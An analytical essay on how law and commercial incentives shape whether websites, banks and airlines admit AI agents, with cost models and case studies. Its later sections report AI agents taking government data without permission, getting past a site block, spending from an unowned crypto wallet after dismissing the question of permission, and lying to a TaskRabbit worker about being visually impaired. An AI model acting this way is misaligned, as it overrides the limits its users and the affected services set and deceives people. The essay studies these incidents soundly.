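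The woman in Leeds runs the model herself, so no screenshot leaves her computer and no company sends instructions back. If Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers, the developers of OpenClaw certainly don't access the airline's, and neither does the company that published the model's weights. Smith left open the possibility that a company could control its agent closely enough to count as accessing the servers itself. No company controls a fully local agent, so the airline could use the hacking law only against her.

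If American law governed her booking, comparing fares without logging in would be safe under *hiQ*. Once she logged in, her valid account would give her access, and on the reasoning of *Van Buren*, using it in a way the airline dislikes would not be hacking. But if the airline closed her account and told her to stay away, and she then let the agent back in through a new account, she would be in much the same position as Power after Facebook's letter. Smith's worry about turning shoppers into criminals suggests that judges would be reluctant to go that far, but his ruling doesn't settle it, because he never reached the question of authorisation.

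The $5,000 minimum gives her limited protection, because the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. At $100 an hour, the airline would reach the minimum with 50 hours of staff time, though it would still have to prove the loss. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that the travel site Booking.com had violated the CFAA by getting another company to enter parts of Ryanair's website, but in January 2025 the judge threw out the verdict because Ryanair had not shown $5,000 of loss.

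In fact she lives in England, where American rulings don't bind the courts. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person lacks the consent of whoever is entitled to control that access. The offence requires no minimum loss. An English court could take a narrower view of the airline's consent than Smith's reasoning suggests, though a prosecution over an ordinary flight booking is hard to imagine.

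The airline has a simpler claim for breach of contract. The customer agreed to its terms when she opened an account, and if they prohibit agents, she has broken them. But damages normally compensate for a loss, and the airline still sold a seat at its usual price. If each agent visit costs the airline 50 pence in lost sales of extras, and a lawsuit costs £20,000, it would need to recover its losses from 40,000 visits to cover the cost of suing. It might win a court order telling her to stop, but seeking one would make more sense against someone who resells tickets in bulk.

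Closing her account is cheaper and needs no court, as long as the airline's terms allow it and consumer law doesn't treat them as unfair. The airline can also try to block the agent technically. Either way, it has to notice the agent first, and the ruling doesn't require her to declare it. In the United States, Amazon has so far failed to use the law to make an agent identify itself, even against a company with lawyers and a known address, so this approach is unlikely to work against thousands of private people.

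The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps the services when the wrongdoing is deliberate. A man who tells his local agent to log in with stolen passwords is the one accessing the accounts, and he can't blame the software. The reasoning helps them less if the agent does something its owner never wanted, such as guessing its way into another customer's booking because that seemed the quickest route to a refund. The Act covers only intentional access. The owner didn't intend the access, and if the agent is a mere tool, it has no intention that the law recognises, so quite possibly nobody would have broken the Act. The other customer might still sue the owner for carelessness, a kind of claim on which Smith expressed no view.

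### Banks that have to open accounts

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, in force since 2018, a bank must let licensed firms read a customer's payment account or start payments from it if the customer agrees, and it can't require a contract with the firm first. The firm identifies itself with an electronic certificate each time it connects, and the customer generally confirms payments in the usual way. A bank may block a firm for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report this to the regulator. Britain adopted the same system and has largely kept it since leaving the EU.

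This resembles Cloudflare's list of verified bots, except that a public regulator decides who is on the list and the bank must justify a refusal. The law can therefore require a service to grant access while still letting it block intruders.

EU lawmakers agreed in November 2025 on a replacement that keeps this arrangement and adds a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw the permissions they have given. The new rules have a long transition period, so banks still follow the old ones.

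None of this obliges a bank to admit the agent in Leeds. Banks owe the duty to licensed firms, and a woman running software for herself isn't a firm providing a payment service. She could connect the agent through a licensed company, but that company could cut her off. If the agent uses her own login, the bank's terms apply.

American law is weaker and less settled. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give consumers their account information electronically, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau issued a detailed rule in October 2024, and the largest banks were to comply from April 2026. Banks sued at once. Under new leadership, the Bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the existing version until the rewrite was finished. Until a rule takes effect, American banks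 largely choose which outside services to connect to and negotiate the terms.

The 2010 law defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress meant people and companies, and Smith's view that an AI agent is a tool would seem to exclude the program from this definition. But if the program is only a tool, a request it makes on its owner's computer is arguably her own, and the law entitles her to the information directly. No rule explicitly treats the request as hers. Section 1033 concerns information, so even a generous reading would not require a bank to let her agent make a payment.

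### WhatsApp and its rivals' chatbots

Competition law can also limit a refusal, but only when the service is powerful and the refusal harms competitors. Meta's ban on general-purpose assistants in WhatsApp's business service, which took effect in January 2026, was an obvious candidate for a challenge under competition law because Meta has its own assistant in WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy while the investigation continued. The same month, the European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that the ban appeared to abuse a dominant position and that it intended to impose temporary measures, because rivals might lose their chance to compete before a final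 decision. Brazil's authority had opened its own case in January.

Meta argued that it had built the business service for companies to answer their customers, that chatbots were straining it, and that people can reach rival assistants through app stores, search engines and websites. Strain would be a fair reason for a limit or a charge, but a less convincing one for admitting every kind of automated customer service and excluding only the products that compete with Meta's. In March 2026 Meta said it would admit rival assistants in Europe for a fee, which shifted the dispute from whether it must admit them to how much it may charge.

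Amazon might face similar questions, since it has its own shopping agents and Perplexity says Amazon is suppressing a competitor. A court would have to find that Amazon dominates some market and that excluding agents harms competition there. Amazon would answer that it is protecting its customers' accounts.

These cases do little to help the owner of a fully local agent, because she isn't offering a rival product and competition authorities rarely act for a single customer. Even if the authorities force WhatsApp to admit competing assistants, Meta could presumably still close the account of an assistant that sent spam.

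## Why services admit or refuse agents

Outside banking and a few competition cases, the law lets services decide which agents to admit. In autumn 2026 Amazon shut out Meta's agent Muse, while Walmart made a deal with Meta to let Muse shop there. They sell many of the same goods, so Muse's risks alone can't explain why they treated it differently. If services are the last point where an agent can be stopped, their reasons for refusing one matter as much as their power to do so.

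### The refusals and deals of autumn 2026

Amazon first asked Meta to take its AI agent, Muse, off Amazon's site. When Meta declined, Amazon stopped its customers from shopping with the agent, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon called Muse a safety risk, according to Fielding's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* (21 September 2026). It cited its Conditions of Use as its authority for the block. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon had little else to cite, because site owners can use robots.txt only against a named visitor, Muse had no name to list, and the Perplexity ruling had made the hacking law less useful. Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

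Other sites followed, as The Verge described in an October article that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. Yelp, the review site, had told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines was stopping agents from booking tickets, and Charles Schwab had joined JPMorgan Chase in keeping them out of customers' accounts. Some users said their agents could no longer get into Cars.com and Amtrak. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) reported on 11 November that United had banned unauthorised agents from booking flights, checking passengers in or changing accounts.

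Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, opened its network of shops to agents. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, mentions that Google enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout automatically, so not every merchant chose to admit agents.

Tunguz (2026) reports in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* that traffic from AI agents grew eightfold between August and October, and that bots of all kinds reached 54% of web traffic. Crawlers and scripts probably account for most of the 54%, and Muse's launch in September would explain part of the growth in agent traffic.

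### Sorting the refusals by motive

A service's stated reason may be true without being the only one.

| Refusal | Reason given | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: Muse | Security, breach of its conditions | Advertising revenue, competition with its own shopping agents |
| United: booking, check-in, account changes | Security, liability under federal rules | Revenue from extras |
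| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab: customer accounts | Security | Revenue from deposits that pay customers little |
| Yelp: agents that don't pay | Revenue | Competition, since an agent that quotes Yelp's reviews can replace a visit to Yelp |
| Cars.com and Amtrak, as users report | None known | Accident |

Services have a real security reason to refuse agents. United objects that an agent needs the customer's personal details and means of payment to book a flight, according to Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). Muse works in a cloud browser, so Meta's servers could handle the logins of a great many Amazon customers. One break-in there, or one prompt injection that works on Muse's model, could expose all those accounts. The woman in Leeds keeps her login on her own laptop, so a mistake there exposes only her account.

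United also says that agents may violate US Department of Transportation and Federal Aviation Administration rules (Campbell, 2026, *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*). Agents could interfere with the airline's duty to tell passengers what they may not pack. If an agent clicks through the page about lithium batteries, the passenger may never read it, and the batteries may end up in the hold. The airline's liability and everyone's safety are both reasons to prevent this. But United could deal with this particular problem by letting the agent book and requiring the passenger to confirm that page herself.

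Neely reads Yelp's rule as admitting agents whose makers pay the right fee. The rule doesn't depend on safety, so it would admit a careless agent if its maker paid and refuse a careful one if its maker didn't.

A competitive motive is harder to prove, because a shop that wants to hamper a rival's agent can usually find something unsafe about it. If Amazon were worried only about the security of its customers' accounts, it should be willing to admit an agent that passed a security review and asked customers to confirm every purchase on their phone. If it refused that agent too, the motive would probably be commercial. The planned blocks on Google and OpenAI fit either explanation, since both companies build shopping agents and would hold customers' logins.

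Some services block agents unintentionally. Neely notes that anti-bot systems built to catch scrapers and fraudsters also catch agents, and *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists this mistake among the causes of blocking. A data-centre address can be enough to trigger such a system, so an accidental block depends on where an agent's browser runs and hardly at all on what the agent is doing.

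The agents named in these refusals were mostly hosted products: Muse, OpenAI's dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from a company called Instinct. Each has an operator that can already watch it and switch it off, so services have so far mainly refused the agents for which a last point of control matters least.

### What a refused customer is worth

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, puts figures on the revenue motive. Advertising and extras such as seat upgrades, trip insurance and extended warranties make up 12% to 20% of revenue at the companies he examined, but 100% to 127% of operating profit. A share above 100% means that the rest of the business loses money. An agent told to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon doesn't look at advertisements or buy an upgrade on impulse. Tunguz infers that Amazon and United block agents at checkout for this reason, though the companies themselves cite security.

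Whether refusing pays depends on what the customer does next. Let m be what an airline gains from one more bare ticket, and e what it earns on average from the extras that people buy when they book for themselves. If the airline admits an agent that buys only the ticket, it gains m. If it refuses, a share k of the refused customers come back and book in person, which brings in k(m + e) per refused customer. Refusing pays when

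k > m / (m + e)

If the flight will be full anyway, one more booking might add only £4, while extras bring in £12. The threshold is then 25%, and the airline can lose seven in ten of the customers it turns away and still gain by refusing. If the plane has empty seats, one more booking might add £100, which raises the threshold to 89% and makes refusing expensive. Company-wide averages, like those Tunguz uses, don't show this difference.

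The formula may also explain why some shops made deals. If a clothes shop earns £10 on a shirt and £1 on extras, it loses money by refusing agents unless more than nine in ten of the refused customers return, and those customers can easily buy from another shop. Amazon can count on more of its customers coming back, and Walmart can gain some of those who don't.

Opponents of blocking are in effect arguing that k is low. Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by saying that a shop that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent*, adds that agents don't complain when a site refuses them but stop sending customers there, which would lower k over time. He runs an AI company and wants shops to welcome agents, but the mechanism is plausible wherever customers have an alternative, so it should be weakest for the largest services.

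### Cloudflare's argument about who pays

Becker's post setting out the Intermediation Principle lists 14 problems that agents create for websites. Rijo sums up the argument as websites bearing the burden of nearly all of them. Site owners planned capacity and income around human visitors, but agents lack human limits and even tolerate "friction no person would".

Disputed purchases are the simplest case. A customer's agent buys an £80 pair of running shoes, and she tells her bank that she never ordered them. The shop dealt only with the agent, so it can't show that she asked for the shoes. They cost the shop £72, so if it loses the dispute and doesn't get them back, it has to sell nine more pairs to recover the loss.

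Stolen passwords give services another reason to refuse agents. An agent that logs in with its user's password looks much like a thief who has bought the password, so the site must either risk admitting the thief or lock out the customer and pay for her call to the help desk. Publishers lose advertising revenue when they serve an article to an agent that summarizes it for its user, because nobody sees the advertisements.

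Cloudflare gave another example when it announced its wallets for agents. A business can easily offer each new customer a free trial, but one person can run dozens of agents. If a trial costs the business £5 in computing and one person signs up 40 agents, the business spends £200 on that person.

Becker's remedy is the Intermediation Principle, which preserves the business relationship and the security responsibilities of a direct visit. The security responsibilities are fairly clear, but it isn't obvious what the business relationship entitled the site to. A person visiting a site directly can ignore or block its ads, and an airline can offer her insurance but can't make her consider it. Cloudflare has written elsewhere that the interests of websites and people using browsers have long been in tension, and that websites want people to see their ads. Taken literally, the principle also helps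 the customer, because an airline that would have sold her a ticket directly should arguably sell it to her through an agent. Cloudflare, whose customers are site owners, leaves that choice to them.

Cloudflare sells remedies for the problems it lists, so it has an interest in making the costs look large. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), published at the end of September, offered site owners tools to see which agents visit, decide which to admit and charge them. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), which announced controls for personal agents, came out the day before Becker's post. A list of costs also doesn't show whether the customers that agents bring are worth those costs.

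Even so, Meta has too little reason to make Muse careful, because if Muse buys the wrong shoes, Meta keeps its user and the shop may lose the money.

### The case against broad blocking

Users are the first to lose when a service refuses agents. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mostly the wealthy can now afford, such as brokers and personal assistants. An agent can compare prices or contest an unfair charge for someone without the time or confidence to do it.

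When a service refuses agents, some disabled people may lose access to it altogether. Someone who can't use a mouse may need half an hour to fill in a form that her agent completes in a minute, or may not manage it at all. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, points out that agents increasingly rely on the same infrastructure as assistive technology. A well-built page, for example, contains hidden labels that let a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud to blind people, identify a button as "Pay now". Agents can use the same labels to navigate. Shops that want agents' business therefore have a new reason to write the labels properly, but shops that want to keep agents out might scramble them. Flanagan says nobody yet knows whether accessibility will improve or get worse.

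Wang and colleagues' agents were recognisable partly because they didn't move the pointer in a continuous path. Blind people who navigate by keyboard don't either, so a site that refused visitors on that evidence would probably refuse some disabled customers.

Refusals combined with private deals also favour large developers. Suppose each agreement with a retailer costs £5,000 in staff time and legal fees, and a useful shopping agent needs 200 of them. That comes to £1 million, or 10 pence per user for a company with ten million users and £200 for a start-up with 5,000. The volunteers behind OpenClaw have no way to sign such agreements on behalf of everyone who downloads it.

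Competition also gives some services a reason to refuse agents. EFF defends automated access partly because comparison shopping tools help people find the best deals, and it sees publishers and big technology companies as the threat. Shops with the worst prices have the most to gain from blocking such tools. Shops and banks also benefit from customers who stay only because switching is tedious, and they could lose those customers if an agent did the tedious part.

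Site owners can reasonably reply that a customer who sends a friend to the shop sends one person, who can be in only one place at a time and would have to answer for stealing. An agent can be in many places at once and doesn't have to answer for what it does, and a site that can't tell careful agents from reckless ones has to set its rules for the reckless ones. Free websites have a stronger case than shops, because if agents do the reading, nothing replaces the lost advertising income, whereas a shop still makes the sale. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, similarly criticizes forecasts of agent shopping for overlooking what will happen to businesses built on the present web.

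### An unstable settlement

Pattison and colleagues call the present balance an "unstable de facto settlement" because it rests on an arms race. They say that before 2024 most scrapers obeyed robots.txt, and sites caught most of the rest with simple fingerprints. Then early AI crawlers ignored the file and disguised themselves, sites denounced all automation as malicious, and agents learned to use ordinary browsers. As technical barriers weakened, site owners turned to contracts, lawsuits and threats. Nikita Bier, who runs product at X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with OpenClaw-style automation. Events since Pattison and colleagues wrote this in July fit their description. Amazon lost its injunction in August and blocked a far bigger company's agent in September.

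Their principles for light regulation start from the user's right to send an agent, which exercises the user's entitlement and needs none of its own. Under these principles, platforms should restrict agents only where there is concrete harm, use the least restrictive means available, and disclose how they treat agents. Agents should identify their purpose and the person they act for.

Under these principles, United could make passengers confirm safety notices themselves, but it would have to justify a total ban on booking agents. Companies that block agents would have to disclose it. The principles would permit many of the autumn refusals if lost advertising counts as a concrete harm. Otherwise, free websites would have to admit agents that bring in no money.

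The proposal would also affect local agents. The woman in Leeds has little reason to tell the airline about her agent while the airline can refuse it without a good reason. If the airline needed one, she would risk less by telling it. Currently, every refusal made for revenue gives developers another reason to make agents look like human users, and thieves can disguise their agents the same way. Blocking agents for commercial reasons may therefore make it harder for services to stop dangerous ones.

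### Harm that the service pays for

The motives behind the autumn refusals suggest a general rule: a service will reliably stop harm that it pays for, and less reliably stop harm that falls on others. The bank's test for questioning a payment, p × L > c, assumed that the bank would bear the whole loss. A service that bears only a share s of the loss gains by checking when

p × s × L > c

Suppose one request in a hundred causes £5,000 of harm, and a check costs £2. The expected harm is £50 per request, so the check is worthwhile for society. A service that bears all the harm will make the check, but one that bears only 3% expects to lose just £1.50 per request without it, so it won't. In this example, checking saves the service money only if it bears more than 4% of the harm.

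Airlines have good reason to screen card payments. If a thief's agent buys a £900 ticket with a stolen card, the airline will usually have to return the money, and it can't resell the seat once the plane has left.

Suppose a man tells his local agent to find out where his former partner has moved. The agent buys her address for £15 from a website that sells such records. It pays with his own card, and a single purchase is far below any rate limit. The website earns money from a sale that puts her, not the website, in danger.

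If the rule is right, services will behave differently once someone makes them bear the losses, and the spam trade offers some evidence of this. The pill sellers' banks earned fees while brand owners bore the losses, and the banks generally acted only once complaints exposed them to penalties. Mail providers limit outgoing spam, although its victims are mostly other companies' customers, because other providers would soon reject mail from one that let spam out freely. The website that sold the address faces no comparable pressure, so it has little reason to ask why the man wants it unless a regulator or a card network steps in.

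## Harmful actions that no service gets to refuse

The man who bought his former partner's address needed a website to sell it to him, and the website could have refused. Some harmful actions need no service's consent. An agent can break into a system without its owner noticing, damage the machine it runs on, or get a person to act for it. Its user can also run a service himself or pay in a currency that doesn't pass through a bank. The easier these routes are, the less harm banks and websites can prevent by refusing.

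### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a public website where the agency Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took files it had no permission to see. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site early on 19 June, Canberra time.

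OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for public tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

The damage seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that he believed no personal information had been taken (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In November he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

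It is still disputed how much of a break-in this was. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) collects the conflicting accounts. The news site The Record found from archived copies of the portal that it had allowed guest access since March 2025, so some of what the agent did may have been open to any visitor. But OpenAI later said the agent had gone further and retrieved credentials, though it had reported no evidence of this in its first email. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published the agent's logs.

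On either account, nobody at Services Australia refused the agent anything, because nobody there knew about it. The agency found out 84 days later, in an email from OpenAI, the company whose agent it was. OpenAI could send that email only because it had kept records of its agents' runs and eventually read them. If the same agent had been running on a private person's computer, with a downloaded model, no company would have had those records, and Services Australia might still not know.

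The portal was one of several cases. An OpenAI model also took unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales parks service in June, and the state government believes it first heard of this in October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". That phrase probably covers much that falls short of a break-in. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes agents hijacking a German wiki forum. Anthropic's agents compromised at least three organisations, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

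Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced a July breach by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI confirmed it. Hugging Face may have noticed what the statistics portal missed because it employs many engineers.

Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require frontier AI companies to report such incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A review for the government also suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it developed. These measures would have helped in the Medicare case, but they would do much less about a fully local agent, because the company that published its model can't report an incident it never sees.

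### The user's own machine

An agent with access to a computer's command line can delete or overwrite whatever its user can. In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and overwrote most of the files with one another. The model ran on Google's servers, but the damage happened on Gupta's own disk, and no bank or website was involved.

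The person harmed in this way is usually the one who installed the agent, and she can protect herself by keeping backups and limiting which folders it may open. Harm to other people is more serious. Someone can use a local model to make sexual images of a colleague or to learn how to prepare a poison, and no outside service is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted models to refuse to produce some material of this kind, but users can remove the refusals from a model they have downloaded.

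A man who learns from an AI agent how to make a poison still has to get the ingredients, and a chemical supplier can ask why he wants them. If the agent makes harmful images of a colleague for him, he can use them immediately. A platform can take them down if he posts them, but by then he may have sent them to the colleague's friends.

### Other people as the agent's hands

When an agent persuades a person to do something, the service deals only with that person. Her password is correct, her fingerprint matches, and she is on her usual laptop. She passes every check for an impostor or a program because she is taking the action herself.

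Fraudsters already rely on actions that no service gets to refuse, such as persuading people to hand over their passwords. Services Australia reported 7 data breaches caused by malicious or criminal action in 2022–23 and 82 in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Most involved customers who gave their details and sign-in credentials to somebody impersonating the agency. The figures don't show whether any of the impersonators used AI, but they show that the method worked before agents could hold a convincing phone conversation with thousands of people at once.

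An agent can also pay people to act for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside researchers tested whether it could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. A researcher helped the model, so the test did not show an agent acting independently. Still, the website behind the CAPTCHA could not have known what had happened, and TaskRabbit could have refused the job if it had known the job's purpose.

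Harmful content can spread without an agent because people pass it on to each other. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, people shared a faked recording in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Nobody has shown that it changed the result. A platform can delete the first post of such a recording and still face thousands of copies from real users who believe what they are sharing.

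Platforms can slow this kind of spread without judging the content. WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, but since 2020 it has let users forward a message to only one chat at a time if the message has already been forwarded many times.

### Services the user runs himself

Sending email from a home computer is difficult because the recipient's provider has to accept it. Hosting a website there is easier because visitors connect to it themselves. An agent could host a fake shop, a forum or a page of stolen documents on its user's own computer, and no platform could refuse the content.

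The broadband provider can still cut off such a site's line, the registrar can suspend its domain name, and browser makers can put a warning in front of the page. But the user can replace most of these companies. In September 2022 Cloudflare stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harassed people, and the Russian company that took over soon did the same, but the forum kept coming back online.

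A site also needs visitors, who usually arrive through links in search results, on platforms or in emails, and the services involved can refuse to carry those links. This is a real obstacle for a fake shop, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to host stolen documents and has already sent the address to a journalist.

### Cryptocurrency

Somebody who keeps cryptocurrency in self-custody holds the private key herself instead of leaving the coins with an exchange. When she makes a payment, her wallet program signs the transfer with that key and sends it to the many computers that maintain the currency's shared ledger. These computers take turns adding the next batch of transfers, called a block. If one of them leaves out a transfer, the next can still include it.

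This has been tried. In August 2022 the United States put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from, and for a while the operators behind more than half of new blocks on the Ethereum network excluded its transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If a share c of blocks excludes a transfer, the average wait is

12 seconds ÷ (1 − c)

so even when three-quarters of blocks exclude it, the payment goes through in about 48 seconds. A bank that refuses a transfer stops it, while these refusals only delayed it.

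The ledger also accepts payments from anyone who has the key, whether or not they own the funds. On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI model in testing found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and used it to make an unauthorised payment that its task required. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning raised the question of permission and then dismissed it, on the grounds that the key was public and the funds "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. If the model had found a bank card instead, the bank could have questioned the payment and the cardholder could have disputed it.

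Stablecoins are a partial exception. These are tokens that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, because a company holds reserves against them. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can freeze their tokens at any address, and both have done so at the request of police. The freeze works whoever holds the key and wherever the agent runs, which makes it the closest thing in cryptocurrency to a bank's control. But the freeze comes after the payment, and a thief who expects it will swap his stablecoins for a currency that nobody can freeze.

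For most purposes exchanges matter more, because few shops or landlords take cryptocurrency, so people have to buy it with ordinary money and sell it again. Exchanges in most rich countries check their customers' identity. But an agent that pays a criminal in cryptocurrency for stolen passwords may never use an exchange.

### Ten doors or one

Even where a service can refuse, the refusal counts for little if another service will do. Suppose an agent can reach its goal through any one of n services, and each refuses it with probability q, independently of the others. Then

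chance that all refuse = qⁿ

If an agent tries ten services and each independently refuses nine times in ten, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The agent succeeds about two times in three, although each service looks well defended on its own. To stop the agent 90% of the time, each service would have to refuse about 99% of the time.

The arithmetic is the other way round when an action has to pass several services in turn. If there are m of them and each stops it with probability s,

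chance that it is stopped = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

Three services that each catch half of harmful actions will together stop 87.5% of them, if an action has to get past all three and their misses are independent. That is far better protection than ten good services when an agent can try each one and needs only one to let the action through.

This is a large part of why a payment from one named account is easier to stop than spam or propaganda. The woman in Leeds has her £640 at one bank, and no other bank can pay it out. The payment has to get past her phone, her bank's fraud software and the bank that receives it. A propagandist doesn't care which forum carries his post. If he sends out 1,000 posts and services refuse 90% of them, 100 still appear, which may be enough for him. Thieves can get some of the same advantage by collecting accounts. If each stolen bank login fails 87.5% of the time, a thief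 with ten of them fails with all ten only 26% of the time.

The Medicare case was a small example of substitution. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare kept the agent out of its non-public data, and the agent looked for an answer to the same kind of question on another agency's website.

The formulas assume that each service decides independently, which is often false. Many sites buy their filters from the same few vendors, and if two sites use the same filter, an agent that fails at one will probably fail at the other. Shared vendors therefore help when the services are substitutes and hurt when they form a chain:

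| | All decide separately | Some share a vendor | All share a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten substitutes, each refusing 90%: chance that all refuse | 35% | 59% (six of the ten share) | 90% |
| Three in a row, each stopping 50%: chance of a stop | 87.5% | 75% (two of the three share) | 50% |

The table assumes that sites with the same vendor always reach the same verdict, but owners choose their own settings, so the effect is weaker in practice. Only a very dominant vendor would change the first row much. Cloudflare handles more than a fifth of websites, so about two in ten sites picked at random would use it, which raises the 35% only to 39%. The table also leaves out the risk that anyone who finds a way past a shared vendor's filter can immediately get into all its customers' sites.

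The assumption can also fail because some agents get in far more often than others. In the decoy tests, OpenClaw entered all nine protected sites, while Scrapy entered one. An average refusal rate of 90% could mean that every agent has a one-in-ten chance at each site, or that one agent in ten gets into every site and the rest get into none. In the second case, the agent that gets in is never refused, so it doesn't need a substitute site.

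A single refusal also doesn't always stop an agent. Forlini describes another OpenAI test, in which a government website blocked an agent that was trying to get hospital data. The agent kept trying, got past the block and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the site doesn't limit attempts, an agent has a 90% chance of getting in within 22 attempts. Sites should therefore count failed attempts and lock out whoever makes too many, as banks do with PINs.

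### When the check comes afterwards

Many services let an action through and look at it later. A forum removes a bad post when somebody reports it, and a stablecoin issuer freezes an address after the theft. How much harm gets done in the meantime is roughly

actions per hour × hours until somebody stops them

Suppose a forum takes six hours to deal with a report. A person who writes two abusive posts an hour will have posted 12 by then. An agent that writes 20 an hour will have posted 120, and if ten accounts do the same, the total is 1,200. To get back to 12, the forum would have to respond in under four minutes, or hold posts from new accounts until someone has looked at them. Speed helps an agent much less against a bank that checks each payment before releasing it.

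Speed also matters in break-ins. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* summarises advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from days to hours. An agency that installs urgent fixes within 48 hours is protected if attackers need five days, but it is exposed for up to 43 hours if they need only five hours. A warning sent to an inbox that staff read once a day could also go unread until after the attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept more frequent brief outages of their public services so that fixes go in faster.

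Some actions can only be usefully checked beforehand, because no response is quick enough once a stranger has read someone's passport details or a newspaper has printed a stolen file.

### Skill, money and accounts

One can fairly argue that services are still the last control point, because most of these routes need something scarce. Breaking into a computer takes skill, hiring people takes money, and a fake shop needs a domain, a payment account and some way to attract visitors. Somebody controls access to most of these things, so an agent that avoids one gatekeeper will usually meet another.

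| Route | What it needs | Who can still get in the way | What better agents change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Skill, an unfixed flaw | The system's owner | Much less human skill needed |
| The user's own machine | Access the user gave | The user | Fewer clumsy accidents, more capable misuse |
| Content people pass on | A first audience | Platforms, usually late | More persuasive and cheaper to make |
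| Hired or persuaded people | A fee, or a phone line and a good story | Job sites, phone companies, the person's own bank | The story can replace the fee |
| Self-hosted service | A connection, visitors | Broadband provider, registrar, search engines | Easier to set up and move |
| Self-custodied cryptocurrency | Coins | Exchanges, stablecoin issuers | Little |

The reply is strongest for money. Making a model more intelligent doesn't add money to its user's account, and a bank can refuse its payments just as easily. A capable agent may earn or steal money, but to spend much of it in the ordinary economy, it has to go through banks or exchanges again. The reply is next strongest for accounts, or at least bank accounts, because somebody has checked the holder's identity.

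No company has ever been able to deny people the skill to hack. Computer break-ins were limited because few people had that skill, and most of those who did had better-paid or more honest work. A hosted model's provider can refuse to help with a break-in, but someone running a downloaded model doesn't go through a provider that could refuse.

It is unclear how much human skill AI-enabled attacks still need, and official assessments have changed within one year. In April the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reported that a frontier model often got stuck in networks divided into separate sections and needed further prompting from a person. It concluded that expert users still mattered and that ordinary defences, properly set up, still slowed AI-enabled attacks. In June ASD and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warned in their *Five Eyes cyber security agencies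 statement* (2026) that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. That same month the agent in the Medicare case got in without an expert directing it to the portal, although it was an unreleased model and the portal may have been partly open.
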